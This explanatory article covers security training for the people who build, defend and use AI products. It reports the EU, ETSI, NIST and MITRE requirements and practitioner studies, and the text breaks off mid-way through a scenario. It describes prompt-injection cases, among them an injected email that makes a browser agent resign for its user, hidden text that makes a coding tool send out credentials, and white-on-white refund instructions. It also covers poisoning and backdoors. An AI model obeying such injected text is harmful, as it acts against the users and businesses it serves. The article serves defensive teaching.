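# Security training for developers, security staff and end-users of AI products

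## What AI security training covers and why it exists

AI security training teaches the people who build, defend and use AI products how attackers manipulate those products, and what each person can do to prevent an attack or limit the damage. It extends older courses that teach programmers to write code without exploitable flaws and office staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Much of the older teaching still applies, since an AI product is software and its users still have passwords. The new risk is that an attacker can change how the product behaves by placing ordinary sentences in a model's input or training data, possibly without breaking into anything.

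### How a language-model product works

Most of these products are built on a large language model, a program that predicts what text should come next. A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, much of it collected from the public web. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Further rounds of training, called fine-tuning, use smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as sample answers written by people, to make the model useful and to discourage harmful output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that different organisations often carry out these steps. A company that offers a customer-service assistant, for example, may rent or download a model that another organisation trained on data the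 company has never seen.

The company then builds an application around the model. Each time a customer asks a question, the application assembles a prompt, the full text the model will read before it answers. The prompt usually opens with the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a concise financial assistant. The conversation so far and the new question come after that. Many applications also search a store of documents for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the customer asks about a firm's quarterly income, the prompt will contain extracts from the firm's results announcement. Retrieval lets a company keep answers current without retraining the model.

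An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as sending email or running code, to carry out a task. The application runs whatever tool the model's output calls for, adds the result to the prompt and asks the model for the next step, repeating this until the task is finished. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that each added capability of this kind enlarges what an attacker can reach. A simple chatbot takes one input and gives one output, and a company can filter both. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so a hostile document retrieved during a web search can affect an unrelated task weeks later.

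### The attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative models partly by what the attacker controls: the queries sent to the model, the outside material it reads while working, some of its training data, or the model itself. They separately classify attacks by aim, which may be to disable the system, make it perform incorrectly, extract private information or bypass restrictions on its use. Because the same technique can serve several aims, identifying an incident as a prompt injection explains how the attacker got in but not how much harm followed.

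**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the person using the model types it. For example, a user might tell a shop's returns assistant that its earlier instructions no longer apply and that it must answer only in rhyming couplets. If the assistant complies, the user has overridden the shop's system prompt. Security writers use "jailbreak" for the related case where a user tries to get around a developer's restrictions on harmful output.

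Injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker does not need to use the product, and the victim is often the person using it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has added invisible text to a CV, telling the model to approve it for interview. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests on an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed the instructions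 and resigned on the user's behalf.

Text of this sort is already on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injection in pages from 1.2 billion web addresses and in results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. About half of the 31,000 matches were harmless, such as tutorials on the subject, which left some 15,400 real cases on 11,700 pages. This is a tiny share of the web, though a phrase search misses anything worded differently. Site operators had placed four-fifths of the injections in the main web sample on their own sites, and common purposes across the whole collection included protecting content from AI systems and detecting bots, so many of the people responsible were not criminals. Models seldom followed the injected instructions in the researchers' tests.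 The most important finding for training is that about 70% of the cases were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so advice to look out for suspicious text would have been little help to someone reading those pages.

**Data poisoning** is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a prankster could fill hundreds of web pages with the claim that a small village invented the sandwich. If developers collect those pages, a model trained on them may repeat the claim long after the pages are gone. Vassilev and colleagues describe a practical attack on training sets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, in which the attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. Attackers can also target fine-tuning, where developers may gather examples and ratings from many contributors. Poisoning a relatively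 small portion of the data can be enough to change a model's behavior.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a translation model might work correctly until a text mentions marmalade, and then reply entirely in capitals. Testers would miss this unless they happened to try that word. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning someone else's training data, or by training a backdoored model and offering it for download. Researchers have built backdoors that persisted through later fine-tuning and safety training, so a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data may not remove a backdoor.

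**Retrieval poisoning** is planting false or hostile documents in a store that a model searches while answering, without changing the model's weights. If someone adds a page to the company wiki falsely declaring every second Friday a holiday, the staff assistant may cite it to anyone who asks about leave. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls material that the model reads while in use. The grouping is sound, but there are two reasons to teach retrieval poisoning separately. First, the wiki page contains a false statement but no instruction to the model, so a defence that looks for hidden instructions will miss it. Second, the repair differs from that for data poisoning, since deleting the page removes the source of the false answer, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

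### Why prompt injection has no complete technical fix

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. On a badly written site, a visitor could type a fragment of SQL into a form and the database would run it. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never executes the text.

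David C explains why nobody can apply the same fix to a language model. The system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved email all reach the model as one run of text. The model uses that text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. A developer can add a line saying that the email below is only data, but that line is also just text in the prompt, and the model may still follow the attacker's text instead.

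Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking outside content so that it stands out, and running detectors on all input. Blocking known phrases is less effective because attackers can keep rewording a request. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. In December 2025, David C concluded that there may never be a full remedy of the kind that exists for SQL injection. OpenAI, which would profit from being able to say otherwise, wrote that month that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

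Neither statement is a proof. The argument covers models that take everything in through one channel, so it would not apply to a design that truly kept instructions apart from data. It also covers only the model, not the whole product. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that somebody with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. If a model can only read strangers' emails and summarise them for their recipient, a successful injection produces a bad summary, but if the model can also make payments, the injection can lead to theft. Ordinary software outside the model can limit what the model is able to do, however confused it becomes, provided somebody has decided what the limits should be.

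Poisoning is hard to fix completely for a different reason. A publisher can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of a dataset so that anyone who downloads it can check that it hasn't changed since. But the data may have been poisoned before the fingerprint was made, and finding poisoned samples in a very large dataset may be extremely hard.

If nobody can rely on the model to reject hostile text, safety depends heavily on what the model is allowed to read and do, and on what data it learns from. People decide all of these, which is why they need training. A developer decides whether an assistant that reads customers' mail can also issue refunds. A data engineer decides whether to accept a dataset of unknown origin. An office worker decides whether to let a browser agent into a logged-in bank account for a task that needs only a web search. Any of them may choose badly if they don't know that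 a sentence in an email can work as a command. Expertise in related fields doesn't prevent such mistakes. David C has found that many security professionals with web experience assume prompt injection is much like SQL injection. An engineer who thinks so may look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, buy a product marketed as one, and then give the model permissions it should not have.

### Who needs teaching, and what kind

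The decisions fall to four main groups. Application developers write the system prompts, connect the tools and set the permissions. Data and model teams choose the training data and the models, and often maintain the document stores. Security staff test the products, watch for attacks and handle incidents. They and the managers responsible for the risk also need to know that no product they can buy will eliminate prompt injection. End-users choose which tasks to give an assistant and which accounts it can use, and they approve or refuse what it proposes.

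General security guidance groups people in a similar way. In *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program*, NIST's guide for US federal agencies, Merritt, Hansche and colleagues (2024) distinguish all users, holders of accounts with special access, and staff with significant security or privacy responsibilities. They expect some people to belong to more than one group. AI products make the groups even harder to separate. According to AI News, a trade publication, a financial firm that fine-tunes an openly available model to detect fraud counts as both developer and operator under a recent European standard. Similarly, an employee who connects an agent to a mailbox, a calendar and a file store is granting permissions to software, which in many organisations used to be an administrator's job.

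These groups need different depths of teaching, which security educators have long divided into awareness, training and education. In NIST's *Awareness, Training, & Education* (2016), awareness focuses attention on security, training produces the skills a job requires, and education combines those skills into a common body of knowledge. For prompt injection, awareness means knowing that a web page can carry instructions meant for an AI assistant. Training enables a developer to remove the ability to send email from an assistant that reads outside email. Education enables someone to examine an unfamiliar product and work out where hostile text could enter and what it could trigger.

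Merritt and colleagues report that managers use the three terms inconsistently. Their guide groups all three under "learning programme", which it describes as a way to reduce risk by changing behaviour and culture, since compliance alone is not enough. The old distinction still helps anyone buying or judging a course. A poster or a twenty-minute video can make people aware of prompt injection, and a vendor may sell it as training, but it gives a developer no practice in restricting what an agent can do.

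### The objection that products should be safe without trained users

Some critics think teaching users is the wrong response altogether. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that OpenAI shifts responsibility onto users by comparing prompt injection to scams that target people. People can learn to spot a scam, the article argues, but prompt injection deceives the software, and finding a technical fix is OpenAI's job. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions instead of broad ones. It is asking customers to make up for a weakness in the product, when most of them cannot see how the product works or what it has just read.

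The history of SQL injection partly supports the critics. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because of better defaults and approaches introduced after a decade of breaches. Website visitors didn't have to learn anything for this to happen, but developers did. The critics' objection is weak when applied to training developers, because they need to know how attackers would misuse a product to make it safe for untrained users. David C lists raising awareness among developers and their organisations as the first step.

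The objection is much stronger for end-users, but not decisive. As long as agents act on people's accounts, somebody has to specify which accounts, and a request for confirmation protects only users who read it and can tell a wrong action from a right one. Researchers have tested whether training makes people better at this, mostly with simulated phishing emails and only rarely with AI products. How much responsibility users can reasonably be given depends on the results of those trials, which later sections examine.

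## What laws and standards require, and what organisations do

Employers that supply or use AI systems in the European Union must by law help their staff understand AI. Most other texts on AI security training are voluntary, although a customer can require a supplier to follow a standard by writing it into their contract. These texts leave most of the course content to the employer, and they deal more with whether training takes place than with whether it changes how people behave.

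### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers "AI literacy". It applies to providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. For example, a bakery that answers customers with a chatbot is a deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is not covered. The Act also applies to some organisations outside the EU, such as those whose AI systems produce output used in the EU.

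Until July 2026, both groups had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new article, employers do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law. In the preamble, the lawmakers say the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, though Article 4 sets no deadline.

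The new wording weakens the employer's duty. An employer now has to show only that it took suitable measures, whereas under the old wording one could ask whether its staff knew enough. An employer that does nothing still breaks the law.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the original and amended Act, shows that employers must still consider the same factors: people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. Employers don't need a separate course for every job, but one that showed the same short video to its machine-learning engineers and its receptionists would struggle to explain how it had considered these factors.

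Article 4 of the EU AI Act gives little guidance on what security training should cover. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed for "an informed deployment of AI systems", together with awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Neither the definition nor the article mentions attacks. An employer could plausibly comply with a course that covers biased hiring tools and invented citations but not prompt injection.

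### The ETSI standard and the UK code

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, deals entirely with security. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based it on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code published in January 2025 and intended to lead to an international standard. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The UK government has promised to update its code to match the standard.

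The first principle in both texts is to raise awareness of AI security threats and risks. The provisions under it are identical apart from spelling. Organisations must include AI security content in their cybersecurity training, and must regularly review and update that content. The training must be "tailored to the specific roles and responsibilities of staff members". All staff must keep up with the latest AI-related threats and any known ways to reduce them. Developers must also receive training in secure coding and system design specific to AI. Organisations should also spread updates through several channels, such as newsletters and bulletins, but this is only a recommendation.

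Neither text is law, although both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In the UK code, "shall" means a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A British company that ignores the first principle can't truthfully claim to follow the code, but the code imposes no penalty. The ETSI standard spreads mainly through contracts and claims of conformity. It recommends that organisations make sure their outside suppliers follow it too, so a bank that adopts the standard may ask whether its chatbot supplier trains its developers.

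The first principle applies mainly to developers, system operators (organisations that put an AI system into use) and data custodians, who control the data a system depends on. The provisions for all staff cover employees who only use AI tools. Consumers are not staff, so ETSI instead requires operators to give them guidance on appropriate use, limitations and ways the system might fail. If developers identify a threat that they cannot resolve, they must tell the operator, and the operator must tell the users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so operators of many AI assistants should already be warning their users about it.

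The guide that ETSI published in May 2025 for an earlier version of the standard gives more detail on course content, using several fictional organisations as examples. In one, a company building a chatbot on a rented model teaches its engineers secure coding and AI-specific weaknesses. Its security chief studies governance and incident response, its risk officers learn threat modelling (working out in advance how somebody might attack a system), and its operations staff learn to maintain security controls in a live product. The guide advises large organisations to review their training materials at least once a year. Smaller ones can keep a log of important developments, discuss them in meetings, and use code reviews and mentoring as developer training.

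This advice is sensible but incomplete as a syllabus. The only defence against prompt injection in the chatbot company's developer training is input validation, which means checking text before it reaches the model. Attackers can often get past these checks by rewording their text. The standard's second principle offers a more dependable defence, which is to limit a system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. A course that taught input validation but not limits on permissions could satisfy an inspector and still leave developers giving assistants too many permissions.

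Neither the standard nor the code requires an organisation to measure whether training changes behaviour. The duty to make all staff "maintain awareness" comes closest, but it does not include a test. ETSI covers conformity assessment in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

### Guidance from MITRE and NIST

Security teams also use non-binding reference works. *ATLAS* (2026), published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues the ways attackers target AI systems, along with countermeasures and case studies. One countermeasure is "User Training" (AML.M0018). According to PromptRiskDB's *User Training*, an unofficial copy of the entry, it recommends that organisations teach AI developers about supply-chain risks and malicious files, and teach users to identify deepfakes and phishing.

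PromptRiskDB lists six attack techniques that this training should help against. They include user execution (AML.T0011), in which the attacker needs somebody to run a harmful file; phishing (AML.T0052); and a subtype of phishing (AML.T0052.000) in which a language model writes messages aimed at particular people. The database's entry on training does not mention prompt injection or agents asking users to approve actions.

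The case studies in ATLAS show why both belong in a course. In one exercise, a security researcher published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw. The add-on contained a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command, and 16 people downloaded and ran the add-on within eight hours. In another exercise, researchers hid instructions in a web page that told Cursor, an AI programming tool, to send out files containing the user's credentials. Cursor asked for the user's permission before running the command, so a user who understood the request could have stopped the attack. An employer could build good lessons on these cases, but would get little help from the short description of AML.M0018.

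The equivalent entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, is more specific about method. *User Training* recommends role-specific teaching for high-risk employees such as helpdesk staff and executives, as well as simulated phishing. Unlike lectures, simulations at least record what people did.

NIST's guide for federal agencies, SP 800-50r1 (Merritt and colleagues), goes further towards measuring results by suggesting ways to evaluate a learning programme. Other organisations may use it voluntarily. It covers cybersecurity and privacy in general, so an employer has to add the AI content.

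NIST's Cyber AI Profile, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework has separate training outcomes for general staff and for people in specialised roles. NIST's NICE framework, a common vocabulary for describing cybersecurity work, includes AI security as a competency area, meaning a set of related capabilities that may apply to several jobs. An employer can use it to write a job description or a course outline, but neither document shows that staff have those capabilities.

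| Text | Status | Who must follow it | Must content differ by role? | What evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, Article 4 | Law, in its current wording since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Employers must consider people's knowledge and the context of use | Suitable measures; no proof of changed behaviour |
| ETSI: EN 304 223 | European Standard, adopted December 2025 | Organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract | Yes | Suitable, up-to-date training; no proof of changed behaviour |
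| UK government: AI cyber security code | Voluntary code, January 2025 | Organisations that choose to follow it | Yes | Same as ETSI |
| MITRE: ATLAS, User Training | Reference catalogue, version 2026.07 | Nobody | Gives separate advice for developers and users | None |
| NIST: SP 800-50r1 | Guidance, 2024 | Written for US federal agencies; optional for others | Yes | Suggests measures of effectiveness |
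| NIST: Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | Separate outcomes for general and specialised staff | Knowledge and skills, with no set test |
| NIST: NICE framework, AI security | Reference vocabulary | Voluntary for private employers | Employers match capabilities to jobs | None |

### How organisations run their programmes

Many programmes do little more than meet requirements like these. The SANS Institute's *AI Is the Second-Biggest Human Risk in the Workplace* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 1,700 people who work on security awareness around the world. SANS sells security training, so it benefits when employers decide they need more. Respondents ranked AI second among the human risks they deal with, up from fourth two years earlier. Social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access, ranked first. The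 ranking shows what practitioners worry about, but it is weak evidence of how often each problem causes harm.

SANS expects these teams to manage three AI risks: employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, agents that act without human review, and "vibe coding", in which people with no background in software have an AI model write programs for them. Vibe coding is a particular problem for role-based training that assigns courses by job title. An accountant who builds an expenses assistant makes a developer's decisions about what it can read and do, but will be assigned the course for office workers.

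Most of the programmes in the survey lack the staff to get beyond basic compliance training. According to SANS Institute, changing a workforce's behaviour takes at least three dedicated staff and three to five years, and building a lasting security culture takes slightly more than four staff and five to ten years. At the survey's average salary of about $124,000, three people would cost roughly $370,000 a year before other expenses.

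These thresholds are useful in budget discussions, but they come from a survey, not an experiment. Organisations with large awareness teams may also have better technical defences and more interested managers, which could account for some of the difference. A small firm can't hire three awareness specialists, so it would probably do better to restrict what its AI tools can access and spend its limited training time on the few people who control those settings.

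Three-quarters of the awareness teams use AI to build and manage their own programmes, while only 2.4% tried it and decided it wasn't useful. These programmes don't necessarily teach AI security, since a team can use a language model to write a quiz about passwords.

*Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026), a November 2026 article in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, describes companies that use AI to personalise simulated phishing emails, hoping that employees will find them more engaging and learn more. These exercises may prepare people for the better-written phishing that attackers can now produce, but they do not teach anyone how to supervise an agent that reads email on their behalf.

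Geller also reported that training linked to a company's own business produces better results than generic courses. This is plausible and consistent with the ETSI standard's rule on roles, but it needs support from trials that measure what people do. Geller found that the established basics remain valuable, but that some of the new problems need their own curriculum.

AI security has become a popular new subject at universities, and some are hurrying to create programmes, but courses are less common than those in conventional cybersecurity or in AI generally. For the next few years, employers cannot assume that a graduate in either field has learned how an attacker might poison a dataset or hide instructions in a document.

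### What an auditor can and cannot learn from records

An auditor checking a programme against Article 4 and the ETSI standard would first want a list of the organisation's AI systems and the people who build, run or use each one. Without it, the auditor can't judge whether the training suits people's roles. The list should include contractors, because Article 4 also covers non-employees who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf. It should also include employees who build their own AI tools, such as an accountant who has made an assistant to handle expenses.

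The auditor would then ask for each role's course materials, with the date and reason for each revision. If a company connected its assistant to the payments system in March but the course still describes a simple chatbot in November, nobody is reviewing the course properly. Completion records and dated bulletins show who received which training and updates. A small firm that trains developers through code review could produce the review comments instead. An organisation that offers an AI product to the public should also keep copies of the security guidance it gave users.

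Most of this is evidence of effort. A completion record shows only that somebody reached the end of a course. A quiz score shows what a person could recall or guess that day. A high score on a question about prompt injection doesn't show whether the same person will refuse a suspicious request from an agent when busy. Even a rise in reports of suspicious behaviour is ambiguous, because staff may have become more alert or attackers more active.

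Records of actual decisions are more informative. The ETSI standard requires organisations to assess the risks of the permissions they give to AI systems, and requires operators to log what systems and users do. An auditor can compare these records with the training records. Suppose a team took a course on limiting permissions in May and released an assistant in June. If the assistant could send email when its job was only to summarise documents, the course did not prevent the kind of mistake it covered. If the permissions were right, the course may be the reason, but so may a cautious manager or a good default setting. To find out which, the organisation would have to compare the team with similar developers who had not yet taken the course.

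## Building a shared understanding across roles

The people who build, defend and use an AI product often have different ideas about how somebody could attack it, and some assume another group is handling the danger. A training programme therefore needs to teach everyone the same small body of knowledge, and its organisers need to know what people already believe before it starts.

### What early studies found

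Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published several studies of what practitioners knew about adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on machine-learning models, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and defences against them. Few companies had products built on language models when this work began, and the researchers did not focus on prompt injection. The results are now mostly of historical interest, although some of the same misunderstandings appear in newer studies.

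Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations. Sometimes one person held both roles. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in standard libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attack. The researchers suggest that the analysts were reasoning from conventional software, where they would expect a large company to have tested its libraries thoroughly. But a library only supplies the methods for training a model, and a model trained with well-tested code can still learn from poisoned data.

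Some organisations also left security to the companies they rented models from, but one machine-learning engineer said that no system would be immune and that the important thing was to know the worst possible outcome. The sample leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care and included no start-ups, so its figures aren't representative of industry as a whole.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, who were asked to draw their systems. Many mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. One took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python module, a ready-made piece of software, and marked it there on his drawing. Malicious modules are a real danger, but checking for them would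 not reveal a backdoor that a model had learned from its training data. Four people thought dealing with attacks on machine learning was somebody else's responsibility, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out.

The participants had one advantage over academic researchers. They often described a whole workflow, with several models and the software around them, while researchers usually studied a single model in isolation. The workflow is a good starting point for teaching prompt injection, because the harm depends so much on what the model is connected to.

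Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website, to find out why companies had so few defences against adversarial machine learning. Nearly half had not heard of it, and all but one had never implemented a defence against it. Several regarded security and machine learning as separate fields. Their employers' compulsory security courses covered passwords and phishing but not attacks on models. Machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other, and it was often unclear who was supposed to defend the model. After the interviewers explained the attacks, some participants wanted to learn more, but others still thought the subject was outside their work. Even if a course supplies the missing knowledge, a manager has to decide who is responsible for defending the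 model.

A survey by Boenisch and colleagues found low security awareness among machine-learning practitioners, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). That paper's own survey of 139 practitioners found that those who already knew about machine-learning security were more concerned about individual attacks. This doesn't prove that teaching raises concern, since worried people may be more likely to study the subject.

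The most common reason survey participants gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach their training data. Yet one of the few attacks participants described came from a partner company's employees who were labelling training data. They felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

None of these studies used a random sample. With 15 or 21 interviews, a study can show that a misconception exists, but not how common it is. The larger survey allows statistical tests, but its participants were volunteers. Some people declined the invitation because they felt they knew too little, so the survey may overstate how much practitioners knew.

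### What newer studies add

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning. It concluded that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no difference. If this were true, a general security course might be enough to make data scientists take the problem seriously.

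The published data do not support the conclusion. The main tables record how relevant people thought security was to machine learning, not how concerned they were about attacks. One of the seven people with a security education chose the top rating, "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one, so if the groups differ on this rating, the difference is in the opposite direction.

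Kakkad and colleagues also made a statistical mistake by treating the probability of one exact table of answers as a p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as unusual as the one observed if background made no difference, so it has to include other possible tables. Calculated correctly from the same answers, it is about 0.07 for security education and 0.80 for security experience, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 139-person survey is better evidence that concern goes together with knowledge, specifically knowledge of machine-learning security.

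Seven of the 12 survey respondents kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media and other online sources. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, which the researchers later tried with students.

Knowing about a security problem does not guarantee that a developer will act on it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI coding assistant. Nobody mentioned security in their first prompt, including people who had just described the relevant flaws in the interview. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of the 14.)

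Only two of the 14 caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One, who had only about two years' experience, noticed that the assistant's code for editing profiles accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included an attack he had not considered. The researchers grouped people by when they had entered the profession, but these groups did not predict who would do well.

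The study had no comparison group working without an assistant, so it can't show that the assistant caused these omissions. The developers may also have taken less care because the code was only for research. But the interview had already got them thinking about security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*, seven of whom worked on customer support. The developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt. Eight worried that the agent would break such rules, and one said that the constraints were "not really constraints". Developers hesitated over fixes that would delay the product, make it less useful or fall outside what they saw as their job. The participants had all dealt with agent risks before, so developers at other companies may be less aware of them.

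Security testers at the same company found that developers had made dangerous assumptions about agent products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two products in 2025, after which the testers asked the development teams what protection they had relied on. One product was an assistant that fixed bugs when a user tagged a bug report. Its developers said that tagging a report meant consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could put instructions in a report that were visible to the agent and hidden from the user. The developers had also assumed that the company's cloud systems were secure enough because those systems had hosted ordinary applications. Two products are too few to show how common these beliefs are, but both had been through a large company's review process.

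### A common core

Everyone who builds, defends or uses an AI product should understand the six statements below. They are based on how the products work and on mistakes researchers have observed, not on a trial in which people were taught them. Each corrects a misconception and comes with a question to test whether someone understands it.

1. **Anything a model reads may steer it.** Many people think that instructions come only from the user or the system prompt, and that an email or a help article is just information. To test this, list everything a product reads and ask which items could carry an instruction. The answer is all of them, including file names and the results that tools return. The word "may" is important, because models often ignore injected instructions, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they tested examples from the web.

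2. **No known filter or form of words stops every prompt injection.** This replaces the analogy with SQL injection, which David C criticised in December 2025 and which leads people to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. Ask them whether an assistant could safely have unlimited access to payments if a filter blocked 99% of attacks. It could not, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

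3. **A model's output is untrusted.** People may assume that text or code from the company's own assistant is as safe as the company's other software. But if an attacker has influenced what the model read, its output may contain the attacker's false claim or command. Show people a plausible summary or piece of code and ask what they would check before using it. For developers, a practical task is a better test than a question. Some of the developers in Bappy and colleagues' study compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work needed checking, but did not consistently ask it for secure code.

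4. **A model's permissions limit the damage it can do.** This replaces the belief that rules in the prompt set the limit. Ask people to suppose that an attacker controls everything the assistant outputs, and to work out the worst thing it could do in the next hour. They should answer by looking at the assistant's permissions. Anyone who replies that the prompt forbids it has missed the point. The limit applies only to what the assistant does itself, since a false summary can still mislead a person who has wider permissions.

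5. **Data needs provenance.** The usual misconception is that data is safe if it is inside the company. Choose a document from the store that the assistant searches, and ask where its text originally came from and who has changed it. "It's internal" is not an adequate answer, because a customer may have written the text before an employee copied it in. Provenance doesn't prove that a document is true, but it helps people decide how far to trust it and what to remove if it turns out to be false.

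6. **Approval protects only against what the approver can see and judge.** This corrects the belief that a user who clicks a button has checked everything that follows. Show people the confirmation screen for a harmful action and ask how they could tell that something was wrong. If the screen doesn't contain the answer, the developers need to change it. Even a good screen needs an attentive reader, and *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that users check an agent's first few actions and then trust the rest.

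People in different roles also need a shared vocabulary. If a data scientist warns about a "backdoor", meaning one in the model, and a security analyst checks the Python modules instead, both may think they have dealt with the problem. A one-page glossary with an example from the company's own product would help prevent this. "Poisoning" needs particular care because data poisoning and retrieval poisoning require different fixes.

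### What each role needs beyond the core

Specialists need to know more about the parts of the system they control. They also need to tell other people what they cannot find out for themselves, so the last column of this matrix is as important as the others.

| Role | Must also know | Must be able to do | Must tell the other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application developers | How the application assembles its prompts; what each tool can do | Trace every path from outside text to an action; enforce limits in ordinary code | What the assistant can do without approval; what the approval screen leaves out |
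| Data and model teams | How data poisoning, backdoors and retrieval poisoning differ; how to repair each | Trace a document, dataset or model to its source; remove bad material and rebuild | Which sources contain text from outsiders; when a source changes |
| Security staff | Why an injected action can look like normal use; what the model's provider does and does not protect against | Test the product with hostile content; find out what the model read before it acted; disable a tool quickly | Which attacks they cannot detect; what they need in the logs |
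| End-users | Which accounts and documents the assistant can reach; which of its actions they cannot undo | Compare a proposed action with what they asked for; refuse it and report it | What they check before approving; what they cannot see |
| Managers responsible for the risk | That some risk of prompt injection will remain; what the worst outcome would cost | Decide whether a permission is worth its risk; make somebody responsible for each trust boundary | Who can stop the product; which risks the company has accepted |

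Course organisers should assign people to these rows by what they do, so an accountant who builds an expenses assistant also belongs in the developers' row. They should not teach everyone the whole matrix, because most office workers will never need to rebuild a document store, and learning how would leave them less time to practise refusing a bad request.

The managers' row deals with a problem that teaching alone cannot solve. The developers in Lee and colleagues' study were reluctant to make fixes they saw as outside their job. If nobody is responsible for the documents that an assistant searches, a developer who has learned about retrieval poisoning may still leave it to the data team, which may never have heard of it.

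### One hostile email

Suppose an online lighting shop has an assistant that reads customers' emails, searches help articles and can issue refunds. A support worker must approve each refund on a screen that shows the order number, the amount and a one-line reason written by the assistant.

A customer writes that a £340 lamp arrived cracked, although it is undamaged. Below the signature, white text on a white background says that the shop has waived returns for this model and tells the assistant to refund the full price and record that the order qualifies.

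**The developer** knew that the assistant might read something misleading. She wrote in the system prompt that customers must return an item before getting a refund of more than £50. She also knew that a support worker would approve every payment, and thought this would catch any mistakes. She therefore let the refund tool pay any amount on any order without checking whether the warehouse had received the item.

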